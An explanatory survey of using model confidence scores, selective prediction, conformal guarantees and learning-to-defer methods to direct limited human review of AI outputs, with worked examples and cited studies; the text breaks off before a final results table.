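# Calibrated model uncertainty and the targeting of human oversight

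## The claim and the argument behind it

Human oversight of an AI system means that people check its outputs and can correct or reject them, or stop the system. People cannot check everything, so researchers have proposed giving each output a confidence score and having a person check the outputs with the lowest scores. The score is meant to track how likely the output is to be right. With good scores, a small team could find most of the mistakes in a large body of work.

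*LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots), lists four forms of human oversight. A reviewer may read each output before anyone acts on it, or a supervisor may monitor the system's overall behaviour. An escalation procedure sends certain cases to a named person within a set time, and an override gives someone the formal right to reject or replace an output. A confidence score can trigger escalation. Reading each output is more thorough, but reviewers tend to start approving outputs without examining them when they have too much to read or the text is fluent enough.

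Pan and colleagues studied 86 deployed agent systems, in which a language model carries out a task over several steps, and found that 74% relied mainly on human evaluation, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). Meanwhile, the amount of work to check is growing. The growth is easiest to see in software, because companies count their code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that lines of code overstate productivity, but someone still has to read them.

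In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) studied code review in the open-source AI projects of 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%, while reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the earlier rate on changes with no detected AI use and to 36% on changes with detected AI use. The share of non-AI changes that received a formal review stayed at about 80%. Comments are only a proxy for attention, since cleaner code would also draw fewer of them.

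One response to overload is to accept less work. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) reports that the preprint server arXiv, facing a surge of machine-assisted papers, limited each submitter in 2026 to two submissions a month. Another response is to use confidence scores to decide which work people check. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) describes the problem for agents that must pause for approval before risky actions: "human attention is finite, and the guard's escalation policy spends it."

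### Ten thousand outputs and a thousand reviews

Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, 500 of them wrong, and reviewers have time to check 1,000. If they choose at random, they will find about 50 errors, because a random tenth of the outputs contains about a tenth of the errors. If a confidence score ranked every wrong output below every right one, they would find all 500 errors in their first 500 checks. Actual scores fall somewhere between. If 60% of the errors are in the lowest-scoring tenth, reviewers who check that tenth will find 300 and miss 200. They would have to check about 6,000 randomly chosen outputs to find as many.

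The 60% is an assumption, and measured figures depend heavily on the task. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) tested several scores on numerical questions about company filings. One small model, Qwen3-8B, got about 30% of the answers wrong, so even a perfect ranking could place only a third of its errors in the lowest-scoring tenth of answers. The best score placed 27% of the errors there. Reviewing the lowest-scoring fifth would catch 45% of the errors, compared with 20% for a random fifth.

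The quality of the ranking can matter more than small differences in accuracy. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits, in which the agent searches a patient's record to answer a question such as whether kidney injury followed a CT scan. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. For the systems to qualify statistically at 76% reliability, humans had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

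A model's confidence scores are calibrated when they match how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones, regardless of their actual values. If a model gave each of the 10,000 outputs a score of 95%, it would be perfectly calibrated, since 95% of them are right, but reviewers couldn't use the scores to decide which outputs to check. If it gave every right output 99% and every wrong one 98%, it would be badly calibrated, but reviewers could find all 500 errors by checking the lowest-scored outputs first. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one; 0.5 is no better than chance. When the number of reviews is fixed, discrimination determines how many errors they find. Calibration matters when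 someone sets a cut-off in advance, such as "check everything below 90%", and needs to know what error rate to expect above it.

How the system handles a low-scoring output is a separate choice. It can abstain (give no answer), flag (give the answer but mark it as needing a check), or defer (pass the decision to a person). Abstaining takes no reviewer time but leaves the user without an answer, and flagging leaves the user to decide whether to check. Deferring always uses reviewer time, and it improves the result only if the person is more likely to be right than the system.

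### The five premises

The claim that confidence scores make scarce oversight go further rests on five premises.

1. The model's confidence is lower on its errors.
2. It stays lower on them after training and in use.
3. A rule based on confidence picks the cases where review pays.
4. People judge those cases better than the model does.
5. The errors left unreviewed are few and mild enough.

Premise 1 is a claim about discrimination, and researchers can test it on any set of questions with known answers. Premise 2 is harder to establish, because developers keep training a model after the first measurements, and users ask it questions that no test set contained.

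Premise 3 adds to premise 1 because a case can be likely to be wrong and still be a poor use of a reviewer's time. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) scored each answer by multiplying its estimated chance of being wrong, how readily a reviewer could correct it, and the severity of the error, then dividing by the resources needed to review it. They tested this on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with room for 144 reviews. Ranking by risk alone and ranking by review value both filled the queue almost entirely with wrong answers, but only about 43 answers in the risk-only queue were errors that could be corrected with the available evidence, compared with about 102 in the review-value queue. The distinction between risk and review value still applies to human reviewers, but the size of the gap may not, because the researchers planted the errors and decided by rule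 which ones counted as correctable.

Whether premise 4 holds depends on how many of the reviewed outputs are right and wrong, as well as on the reviewers' skill. In the running example, the 1,000 reviewed outputs include 300 wrong ones and 700 right ones. Reviewers who correct 70% of the wrong outputs and spoil 5% of the right ones remove 210 errors and add 35, which leaves 175 fewer errors. If the cases are so hard that reviewers correct only 40% and spoil 20%, they remove 120 errors and add 140, which leaves 20 more errors than if no one had reviewed the outputs.

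Even with perfect reviewers, 200 wrong outputs go out unchecked. That is 2% of the total, down from 5%, which may be good enough for product descriptions but probably not for drug doses. Premise 5 can fail on a single case if that case is bad enough.

### Where a confidence score comes from

Developers can obtain a score for a language model's answer in four main ways.

- **Token probabilities.** A model generates text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each. The average over the answer is available at no extra cost.
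- **A stated number.** The developer asks the model for its confidence along with the answer, as in the clinical audits of Chatrath and colleagues.
- **Agreement between samples.** The developer runs the same question several times and counts how often the answers match. Wang used eight extra runs per question, which makes this the most expensive of the four.
- **Internal activations.** A small classifier, called a probe, learns to predict from the numbers inside the network whether the answer is right. Running it costs almost nothing, but it needs training examples with known answers and access to the model's internals, which companies that sell a model over the internet rarely give.

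Some methods mix these. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed a model its own answer, asked whether the answer was true, and used the probability of the token "True" as the score, which they called P(True). They also trained models to estimate P(IK), for "I know", which is the probability of answering a question correctly, computed before there is an answer to inspect. On kinds of task absent from its training, P(IK) still partly separated answerable from unanswerable questions but was poorly calibrated. In this small-scale case, premise 1 held up better under a change of task than calibration did.

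Training also affects a model's calibration. Developers first train a base model only to predict text. Later training, called post-training, includes imitation of example answers, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, and preference training, which rewards the answers that people, or a model of their judgments, prefer. In the best-known form of preference training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model rates highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the comparisons without the reinforcement-learning step. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) counts these methods among the means of preventing harm from current systems. They can also distort the scores that overseers would like to use. Kadavath and colleagues found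 that their base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and that larger models were better calibrated. Versions trained with RLHF looked miscalibrated until the researchers adjusted the temperature, a single setting that sharpens or flattens all of a model's probabilities.

### Early statements of the idea

The idea is older than large language models. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a kind of learning algorithm that may answer "I don't know". Inputs arrive one at a time, in an order that an adversary may choose. For each input, the algorithm either predicts the output or declines, and after declining it observes the true output, possibly with noise. With probability at least 1 − δ, every prediction in a run must be within ε of the truth. The algorithm may decline at most B(ε, δ) times, a bound that ideally grows only polynomially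 in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem.

One of their examples is a bar with *n* regulars. One regular starts a fight whenever present, unless a certain other regular is there to keep the peace. The owner doesn't know who either of them is and wants to predict, from who is in the bar, whether a fight will break out. The algorithm lists all *n*(*n* − 1) possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker. It predicts only when every remaining pair implies the same outcome. Otherwise it declines to predict, and the outcome then rules out at least one pair. It never predicts wrongly, and with ten regulars it declines fewer than 90 times, although 1,024 groups could turn up.

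Such an algorithm makes none of the errors that premise 5 is about unless the run fails, which has a small probability δ. But it may have to ask a very large number of questions. For one simple class of rules over *n* yes-or-no variables, an algorithm that may guess makes at most *n* + 1 mistakes, while one that may never be wrong can need on the order of 2^(*n*/2) requests for the answer. With 40 variables, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with roughly a million requests, which is more than any review budget would cover.

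Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, brought the idea into alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as their operators intend. In a parable they retell, the US army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks were photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, so the network learns to sort pictures by brightness. A better classifier would detect that the data contain no Soviet tank on a cloudy day and query the user. Taylor and colleagues called this problem inductive ambiguity identification and wanted methods for "querying the user only when necessary". They judged the 2008 framework promising but far from sufficient, because efficient algorithms existed only for simple classes of rules and the guarantees assumed that one of the rules under consideration was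 correct. Neural networks, by contrast, were "notoriously overconfident". *Reliable prediction*, an early essay on the same theme, says that a system that predicts human answers should use its prediction where it is likely to be reliable, and otherwise ask the person and keep the answer as training data.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei and colleagues discuss several ways to direct limited human oversight to where it is most useful. Their section on "Scalable Oversight" gives the example of a cleaning robot. Nobody can spend hours inspecting every office it cleans, so it should learn mostly from signals that are easy to obtain and request a careful evaluation where it would learn most. Elsewhere they suggest that an agent check dangerous actions with a person, which works only if it can tell risky actions from safe ones. For unfamiliar inputs, they want a model that "knows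 when it is performing badly" and, ideally, then acts cautiously or seeks human help. Some of them had seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings make confident errors on other speech, and they warned that a medical classifier could be so confident in a wrong diagnosis that no person reviews the case.

Much of the work on scalable oversight since then has focused on how a person can judge an output that is hard to judge, for instance by having two AI systems debate it. *The Oversight Game* (2025) separates that question from the question of when to apply oversight, which confidence scores address. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues proposed giving each case to whichever rater, human or AI, is more likely to rate it well, with confidence as one possible guide. In 2026, former Google DeepMind researchers founded Sampura Research, a nonprofit that works on combining human and AI judgment,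 with an initial grant of $11 million.

The claim describes a synergy because the scores would come from research done for other reasons. Kadavath and colleagues studied confidence because they wanted honest models, and an honest model has to represent accurately what it does and does not know. Researchers on robustness want a system to detect unfamiliar inputs so that it does not act on them blindly. If either effort succeeds, reviewers can use the resulting score to choose better which outputs to check. Suppose such work raised the share of all errors that fall in the lowest-scoring tenth of outputs from 60% to 80%. The same 1,000 reviews would then find 400 errors instead of 300. With the old score, 200 errors remain among the 9,000 unreviewed outputs, so finding another 100 by random checks would take about 4,500 more reviews. The reviewers' corrections can also serve as training data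 on the cases where the model was weakest.

Better calibration does not always change which outputs reviewers read. If a correction lowers all of an overconfident model's scores without changing their order, its stated confidence becomes more accurate, but reviewers who can read only 1,000 outputs would still read the same ones.

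## Answering only above a confidence threshold

In selective prediction, a model answers only the cases where its confidence exceeds a threshold, and leaves the others unanswered or passes them to a person. Someone has to choose that threshold when the number of reviews isn't fixed in advance.

The idea comes from machines that read print. In a 1957 paper that Agrawala (1977) reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, the engineer C. K. Chow considered a device that reads magnetic-ink numerals on cheques. Worn print and electrical noise make some characters ambiguous, so Chow allowed the device to reject a character instead of guessing. He assigned a loss to each outcome (right, wrong or rejected) and worked out which characters the device should reject to minimize the expected loss.

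### What a review costs and what an error costs

Suppose a review costs *c*, an error that goes out unreviewed costs *w*, and an answer is right with probability *p*. Releasing the answer without review has an expected cost of *w*(1 − *p*). Reviewing it costs *c*, provided the reviewer always ends up with the right answer. Review is therefore the cheaper choice when *c* < *w*(1 − *p*), which is the same as

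*p* < 1 − *c*/*w*.

This is Chow's rule with no penalty for a right answer. The rule must change when reviewers also make mistakes, which the next section covers.

The confidence threshold is 75% if an error costs four times as much as a review, and 98% if it costs fifty times as much.

Suppose the model overstates its chance of being right by ten percentage points throughout. With the 75% threshold, it releases by mistake answers whose true probability of being right is between 65% and 75%. The worst of these has an expected cost of 1.4*c*, so skipping the review loses 0.4*c*. With the 98% threshold, the answers released by mistake have true probabilities between 88% and 98%. The worst has an expected cost of 6*c*, so skipping the review loses 5*c*, over twelve times as much, because errors are more expensive in this case.

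They are also harder to correct. In the first case, the operator can raise the threshold to 85%. In the second, the threshold would have to be 108%, but scores stop at 100%. Every answer with a true probability of being correct of 90% or more scores 100%, so no threshold can separate the answers that need review from those that don't.

Errors in a confidence score matter only if they move an answer across the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that a system with a threshold of 80% makes the same decision whether the true probability is 88% or 96%. If a model gives 99% confidence to answers that are right 90% of the time, the error does no harm at a threshold of 75%, but at 98% the model gives all of these answers when it should withhold them.

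When some errors are worse than others, the operator has to estimate the expected loss on each case, not only the chance of an error. Vasilyev, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Conditional Risk*, compared two ways of doing this for an image classifier whose average loss was 1.30. The first method estimated the probability of each possible label and computed the expected loss from those probabilities, while the second trained a network to predict the loss directly. With the same strong network architecture, the first method was off by 0.28 on average and the second by 2.77. Recalibration doesn't always help, since applying a standard recalibration step to the first method raised its error to 1.71.

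### The trade-off between coverage and risk

The penalties for mistakes and abstentions are often hard to set. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot that can hand control back to the driver, where nobody knows how heavily to penalize a handover or a mistake. They suggest choosing a tolerable error rate instead and answering as many cases as possible without exceeding it.

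Coverage is the share of cases the model answers without review, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. In the running example, reviewers check 1,000 of 10,000 outputs and find 300 of the 500 errors. Coverage is 90%, and 200 errors remain among the 9,000 unreviewed outputs, so selective risk is 2.2%. With no reviews, coverage is 100% and selective risk is 5%.

A risk-coverage curve shows every such pair, with coverage on the horizontal axis and risk on the vertical. Its right-hand end is the model's overall error rate, here 5%. Raising the threshold moves the operating point to the left. If the scores are unrelated to correctness, the curve stays flat at 5%. If they rank every error below every right answer, risk falls to zero at 95% coverage. Real curves usually lie in between. A later section compares several metrics that condense a curve into one number.

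How far the error rate falls depends on the confidence score as well as the model. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested two scores on the same network, which classified photographs from the ImageNet collection. At 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% when the score was the network's highest output probability, but more than 20% when the score was based on how much the output varied as they randomly switched off parts of the network.

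Chow (1970) proved in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* that, when the probabilities are exact, each further rejection removes fewer errors than the one before. On a yes-or-no question, the model's preferred answer always has a probability of at least 50%, so even a reviewer who takes the most doubtful cases will find, on average, at most one error in every two reviews. With *n* possible answers, the limit is 1 − 1/*n* errors per review.

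If the probabilities were exact, the operator could also calculate the error rate without checking any answers, by averaging 1 − *p* over the answers released. Chow proved a general form of this relation and suggested using it to estimate error rates from rejections alone. In a 1972 paper that Agrawala also reprinted, Fukunaga and Kessell found that the estimate was too low when they inferred the probabilities from a limited sample. It will also be too low if the model is overconfident, so the operator needs cases with known answers to promise an error rate.

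### How a threshold gets a guarantee

Geifman and El-Yaniv start with a trained model, a score, a target error rate and a set of labelled cases that the model has not seen.

1. Sort the labelled cases by score and put a trial threshold in the middle.
2. Count the model's errors above the threshold.
3. Work out how high the true error rate could be, given so few errors. This upper bound is the rate at which a count this low would turn up with only a small probability, set in advance.
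4. If the bound is below the target, lower the threshold to answer more cases. Otherwise, raise it.
5. Repeat, halving the range each time, and keep the final threshold and its bound.

Because the procedure tests several thresholds, one is more likely to pass by chance. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore divide the allowed probability of failure by the number of thresholds tested.

Guarantees need a lot of data because of the third step. If a model makes no errors on 100 cases, the true error rate could still be almost 3% at the usual 95% level of certainty. Geifman and El-Yaniv required 99.9% certainty and had about 5,000 labelled images for the two smaller tasks and 25,000 for ImageNet. The table gives the share of new images the model could answer under two of their targets.

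| Task | Coverage at 2% error | Coverage at 5% error |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 84.7% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 21.3% | 44.5% |
| ImageNet, one guess | 25.9% | 48.8% |
| ImageNet, five guesses | 59.4% | 88.5% |

The error rates on the new images stayed below the target in all eight cases. But on CIFAR-100, guaranteeing an error rate of at most 2% meant sending almost four in five images to a person.

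Conformal prediction, a second way to get a guarantee, produces a set of possible answers instead of one answer with a score. Vangala and Navya (2026), in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, use it to sort news articles by topic. For each labelled article, they subtract the probability the model gave to the true topic from one. With 99 labelled articles and a 10% limit on how often the set may omit the true topic, they would take the 90th smallest of these numbers. If that number is 0.7, the set for a new article contains every topic to which the model gives a probability of at least 30%. If the model gives an article 85% for politics and 10% for health, the set contains only politics, and the system labels the article automatically. If it gives 50% for politics and 40% for health, the set contains both, and the article goes to a person.

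The set will contain the true topic at least 90% of the time. An automatic label can be wrong only when the set omits the true topic, so at most 10% of all articles will get a wrong automatic label. This is weaker than a limit on selective risk. If the system defers half of the articles, up to 20% of the labels it assigns itself could be wrong.

Both guarantees are averages over cases like the labelled ones, so they don't give the chance that any particular answer is right, and the errors may all fall on one kind of case. The conformal guarantee also averages over possible sets of labelled cases, so a single deployment can do worse. Vangala and Navya found that with 100 labelled examples per language, the share of prediction sets containing the correct answer typically varied by about three percentage points around the 90% target.

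Neither guarantee holds when the population changes, and such a change also causes errors that no score detects. Vangala and Navya saw this in AfriSenti, a collection of tweets in African languages labelled by sentiment. The share for Moroccan Arabic dropped to 79.8% when they set thresholds on the official development data and tested them on the official test data, but returned to 90% when they pooled the two sets and split them at random.

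*Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) was an early application of the conformal method to robots. A language model plans a robot's actions from spoken or written instructions, and a system called KnowNo uses conformal prediction to narrow the candidate actions to a set. If one action remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, for instance because two cups on the table fit the request, it asks a person. The method keeps the sets as small as possible on average to limit how often the robot asks for help.

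### Certified deferral with stated confidence

Many language models are available only through a text interface, where the easiest confidence score to get is a number in the model's own output. Shen's *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) tests whether that number can support a guarantee. It covers eleven models small enough to run on a laptop and two multiple-choice tests, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and TruthfulQA (questions whose wrong options are common misconceptions).

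Shen proved a limit on temperature scaling, the usual way to correct overconfidence. Temperature scaling turns each confidence into odds and shrinks them towards even. A stated 90% is odds of 9 to 1, which might become 3 to 1, or 75%. A confidence above 50% never falls below 50%, however strong the correction, so no temperature can calibrate a model that always states more than 50% but is right less than half the time. The average gap between its confidence and accuracy will be at least 50% minus its accuracy. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, was right on 22.4% of the TruthfulQA questions, so its gap could not fall below 27.6 points, and the best temperature left a gap of 28.3. Eight of the 22 combinations of model and test ended up within about a point of their limits.

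Platt scaling, which can also shift all the odds by a constant factor, doesn't have this limit. It cut the same model's gap on the science questions from 50 points to 2, making its stated confidence accurate on average. But it didn't change the order of the answers, so the model's AUROC was still 0.52, barely better than chance, and its confidence was still nearly useless for choosing which answers to review.

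Shen based the guarantee on 200 labelled questions per test and the same kind of bound that Geifman and El-Yaniv used, with 95% certainty. Three of the 22 combinations qualified at an error limit of 20%.

- Qwen2.5-14B on the science questions, answering 99.8% of them with 8.1% errors.
- Qwen2.5-7B on the science questions, answering 93.3% with 10.8% errors.
- Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA, answering 43.6% with 14.2% errors.

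The first two qualified mainly because the models were accurate, with error rates of 8.2% and 12.1% without any threshold. The threshold made much difference only on TruthfulQA, where it cut the error rate from 21.5% to 14.2% but deferred more than half of the questions. One of the deferred questions was a legal question about domestic violence, on which the model stated 90% confidence. Platt scaling lowered this to 69.6%, just under the threshold of 70.2%, and the model's answer was wrong.

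No combination qualified at an error limit of 10%, partly because there were only 200 labelled questions. To qualify, a model that answers all 200 can get at most 12 wrong, or 6%, and fewer once the bound accounts for trying several thresholds. Larger models might do better, and Shen did not test open-ended answers.

The thresholds also did not carry over from one test to the other. When Shen took thresholds chosen for a 20% error rate on the science questions and applied them to TruthfulQA, all five models tested exceeded that rate. Llama 3.1-8B still answered 96% of the questions and got about half of those wrong.

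### One threshold for different groups

A threshold can fail in the same way within a single population if the model is weaker on some groups than others. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) gives a medical example. Doctors treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a network trained on X-rays can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It then tends to miss untreated patients, who have fluid but no tube. Because the network treats the missing tube as good evidence of health, it can be confident when it is wrong.

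Jones and colleagues tested models on five image and text datasets containing shortcuts of this kind, and raising the threshold improved average accuracy on all five. On MultiNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, answering only the half of the examples where the model was most confident raised accuracy from 77% to 95% in the second-weakest group, but only from 65% to 75% in the weakest. On CelebA, where the model judges hair colour from photographs, accuracy in the weakest group fell as the threshold rose.

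A group's accuracy can fall because a threshold removes the least confident answers, whether they are right or wrong. Suppose a model is wrong on most of a group, including most of the answers it is confident about. Its few right answers are mostly low-confidence, so the threshold removes them first. Jones and colleagues proved that, for confidence distributions of a certain regular shape, a group's accuracy before abstention determines whether it gains or loses. Training the model to be about equally accurate on every group largely solved the problem, and abstaining then helped all of them. This training requires knowing which group each example belongs to.

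Operators can also use several thresholds without changing the model. Chow's single threshold is optimal only if the model's probabilities are exact. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of remote-sensing images, shows that when the probabilities are inexact, a separate threshold for each class gives a better trade-off between errors and rejections.

Vangala and Navya did the same for languages. They trained one inexpensive classifier on news in 16 languages, most of them African, and set a single threshold on the pooled data to keep wrong automatic labels below 10% of all articles. On average, the prediction set contained the true topic 90% of the time, as intended, but an operator who looked only at that average would have missed the problem with Somali, where the figure was 77.5%. The system labelled about nine in ten Somali articles itself and got a fifth of those labels wrong, which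 is about 19% of all Somali articles.

With a separate threshold for each language, every language came within about a point of 90%, and 94.4% of the automatic Somali labels were right. The share of articles deferred to people became very unequal, at 42.9% for Somali, 26.4% for Tigrinya and 16.5% for Swahili, but under 5% for Amharic, Yoruba and chiShona. Across all languages, it rose only from 6.6% to 10.1%. The new Somali threshold was stricter than the promise required, since only about 3% of Somali articles now received a wrong automatic label.

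Tweets are harder to classify, and with separate thresholds the system deferred about 85% of those in Amharic and Xitsonga and 34.6% of those in Igbo. The overall share deferred hardly changed (58.4%, compared with 59.4% under the pooled threshold), so the separate thresholds mostly moved reviews from one language to another. The pooled threshold did worst on two languages absent from the training data. It let the system label 9.3% of Oromo tweets and 16.8% of Tigrinya tweets, and only about a third of those labels were right, roughly the same as guessing among three options. Separate thresholds sent at least 95% of the tweets in both languages to a person.

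Vangala and Navya estimate that 100 to 200 labelled examples per language are enough to set the thresholds. Reviews need more planning, because they require people who read the language. The pooled threshold deferred 9.5% of Somali articles, and a newsroom that hired Somali reviewers for that workload would need more than four times as many after switching to per-language thresholds.

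## Deferring when the reviewer is likelier to be right

Chow's rule assumes that the reviewer is always right. Real reviewers make mistakes, more on some cases than others, so a threshold on the model's confidence can send them cases they will get wrong. Learning to defer means training a system to choose between its own answer and a person's in each case, based on how accurate each is.

Let *q* be the chance that the answer is right after a person has reviewed the case. With *p* still the model's chance of being right, *c* the cost of a review and *w* the cost of an error, deferring has an expected cost of *c* + *w*(1 − *q*), compared with *w*(1 − *p*) for releasing the model's answer. Deferring is cheaper when

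*q* − *c*/*w* > *p*.

The system should defer when the reviewer's chance of being right, *q*, minus a penalty for asking, is higher than the model's. If *q* is 100%, this is Chow's rule.

In a hypothetical example, there are 100 X cases and 100 Y cases, and reviewers have time for 100 in total. On X cases the model is right 60% of the time and a reviewer 50%. On Y cases the model is right 80% of the time and a reviewer 99%. A confidence threshold sends reviewers the X cases, where the model is less sure, and accuracy on those falls by 10 points. The deferral rule sends them the Y cases, and accuracy on those rises by 19 points. Of the 200 answers, 140 are right with no review, 130 with the threshold and 159 with the deferral rule. If each review counted as a fifth of an error, even the Y cases should stay with the model, because 99% less 20 points is 79%, which is below the model's 80%.

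In the running example, 300 of the 1,000 reviewed outputs are wrong. If reviewers correct 70% of these and wrongly overturn 10% of the 700 right ones, they remove 210 errors and add 70. Total errors then fall from 500 to 360, compared with 200 if reviewers made no mistakes. The share of reviewed outputs that are right rises from 70% to 84%, and this 14-point gain is the average of *q* − *p* over those outputs. If reviewers instead overturned 30% of the right ones, they would add as many errors as they removed.

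Review can reduce errors on average but add them in some types of cases. If 200 of the 1,000 outputs are X cases, reviewing them adds 20 errors. Reviewers could skip them and instead check 200 Y cases that weren't queued because their scores were too high. That would avoid the 20 added errors and remove 38 others, leaving 302 errors for the same number of reviews.

### Training a system to defer

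Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced learning to defer with the example of a model that detects melanoma and can pass a patient to a doctor. The model is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment, so a rule that defers whenever confidence is low would pass those patients to the doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should answer despite its low confidence. They also proved that the older approach, which applies a fixed penalty for each case the model declines, is a special case of learning to defer in which the reviewer's expected loss is the same on every case.

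The researchers tested the idea by predicting reoffending from criminal defendants' records. A second model with extra information stood in for the human reviewer. They flipped its predictions for younger defendants 30% of the time, which made it less accurate overall than the first model. The system learned to defer more of the older defendants' cases and fewer of the younger defendants', and its best versions were more accurate than either model alone. A threshold on the first model's score could not have done this, because the score contains no information about where the reviewer is weak.

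The quantity to minimise is the error rate of the whole system, which counts the model's errors on the cases it keeps and the person's errors on the cases it defers. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, can't minimise a count directly, because a tiny change to the network usually leaves the count the same. Researchers therefore train on a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proposed one that needs only one extra output on an ordinary classifier. The network gives a raw score to each possible answer and to "defer", and a standard function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares *s* that add up to one. For a training case with true answer *y* and the person's answer *m*, the loss is

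*L* = −log *s*(*y*) − 1[*m* = *y*] · log *s*(defer).

The first term is the usual training loss for a classifier and shrinks as the share of the true answer grows. In the second term, 1[*m* = *y*] equals one if the person was right and zero otherwise, so a larger share for "defer" reduces this term only when the person was right. In use, the system defers if the share of "defer" is at least as large as that of every answer.

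Mozannar and Sontag proved that this loss is consistent, meaning that a system that minimises it follows the optimal rule, given unlimited data and a network that can represent any function. At the minimum, the shares are proportional to the probability of each answer and the probability that the person is right. For a Y case with two possible answers, those probabilities are 80%, 20% and 99%. Dividing by their sum gives shares of 40%, 10% and 50%, so the system defers. For an X case, 60%, 40% and 50% become 40%, 27% and 33%, so the system answers. The loss of Madras and colleagues is not consistent, and in one of Mozannar and Sontag's tests a version of it learned never to defer.

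Their most realistic test used CIFAR-10H, which adds about fifty people's labels to each of 10,000 small photographs of ten kinds of object. For each photograph, they drew one label at random to stand for the person's answer, which was right 95.2% of the time. They used half of the photographs for training and half for testing. Another 50,000 training photographs had true labels but no human answers, so they predicted where the person would err on those. The alternative was to train a classifier and a separate predictor of the person's accuracy, then defer whenever the person's estimated accuracy was higher than the classifier's.

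| Method | Accuracy of the system | Share the model answered | Model's accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training with the surrogate loss | 96.3% | 51.7% | 99.2% |
| Comparing two separate estimates | 95.1% | 79.5% | 96.1% |

Comparing separate estimates was no more accurate than the person alone. Joint training was about one percentage point more accurate, which it achieved by deferring almost half of the photographs to the person. These figures imply that the person was right on about 93% of the deferred photographs, two points below their overall rate.

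### Estimating the reviewer's accuracy

A system that weighs the cost of a review needs an estimate of *q* itself, because it has to compare *q* − *p* with *c*/*w*. With the softmax loss, the share *s* for "defer" should equal *q*/(1 + *q*) at the optimum, so the estimate of *q* is *s*/(1 − *s*). But the network can produce an *s* above one half, which gives an estimated probability above 100%. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, found such values on 39.4% of test photographs in a simulation where the person was right 75% of the time on five kinds of object and guessed on the other five.

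Their one-versus-all loss turns the task into separate yes-or-no questions, one for each possible answer and one for whether the person will be right. With *g* for a raw score and φ(*z*) = log(1 + *e*^(−*z*)), which is small when *z* is large and positive, the loss is

*L* = φ(*g*(*y*)) + Σ φ(−*g*(*k*)) + φ(±*g*(defer)).

The first term raises the score of the true answer. The sum lowers the score of every wrong answer *k*. The last term takes a plus sign if the person was right and a minus sign if not, so it trains *g*(defer) only to predict whether the person is right. The estimate of *q* is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*g*(defer))), which always lies between 0 and 100%. Because this estimate no longer shares a fixed total with the answers, a high score for one doesn't have to lower the others. This loss is also consistent.

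In the same simulation, the average gap between the person's estimated and actual accuracy fell from 7.6 points to 3.0. The 7.6 figure was calculated after impossible estimates were capped at 100%. Verma and Nalisnick also tested photographs of skin lesions, replacing the dermatologist with a second network, which was given patients' details. The softmax estimates understated the second network's risk of error, while the one-versus-all estimates were much closer. If a system overestimates its reviewers' accuracy, it defers to them too often, and people who rely on it will expect fewer errors than occur.

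### Exact solutions and a plain threshold

Consistency guarantees little for a model too small to represent every function. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) built artificial tasks that a simple system could handle without error. One straight boundary separated the cases to defer, where the person was always right, and another sorted the rest correctly. Models trained with the earlier consistent losses missed this solution because those losses kept penalising them for failing to learn cases they should have deferred.

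Mozannar and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can always find such a pair of boundaries, or even one much better than guessing, unless NP = RP, which complexity theorists consider very unlikely. Their exact method uses an optimisation program. For each training case, the program has one yes-or-no variable for whether the case goes to the person and another for whether the model gets it wrong. It minimises the errors on the training data and can cap the share deferred, but it is practical only for moderately sized datasets. On one noisy artificial task with 1,000 training cases, where the best possible error rate was 7.5%, the method had an error rate of 11.2%, compared with 21.4% for the best earlier method.

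For larger problems they proposed a new loss, −2 log(*s*(*y*) + 1[*m* = *y*] · *s*(defer)). When the person is right, the model can lower this loss equally well by answering correctly or by deferring, so it doesn't have to learn to answer the cases that the person gets right. They compared it with the earlier methods and with a plain threshold on the model's confidence. The table gives the accuracy of the whole system on some of their tasks.

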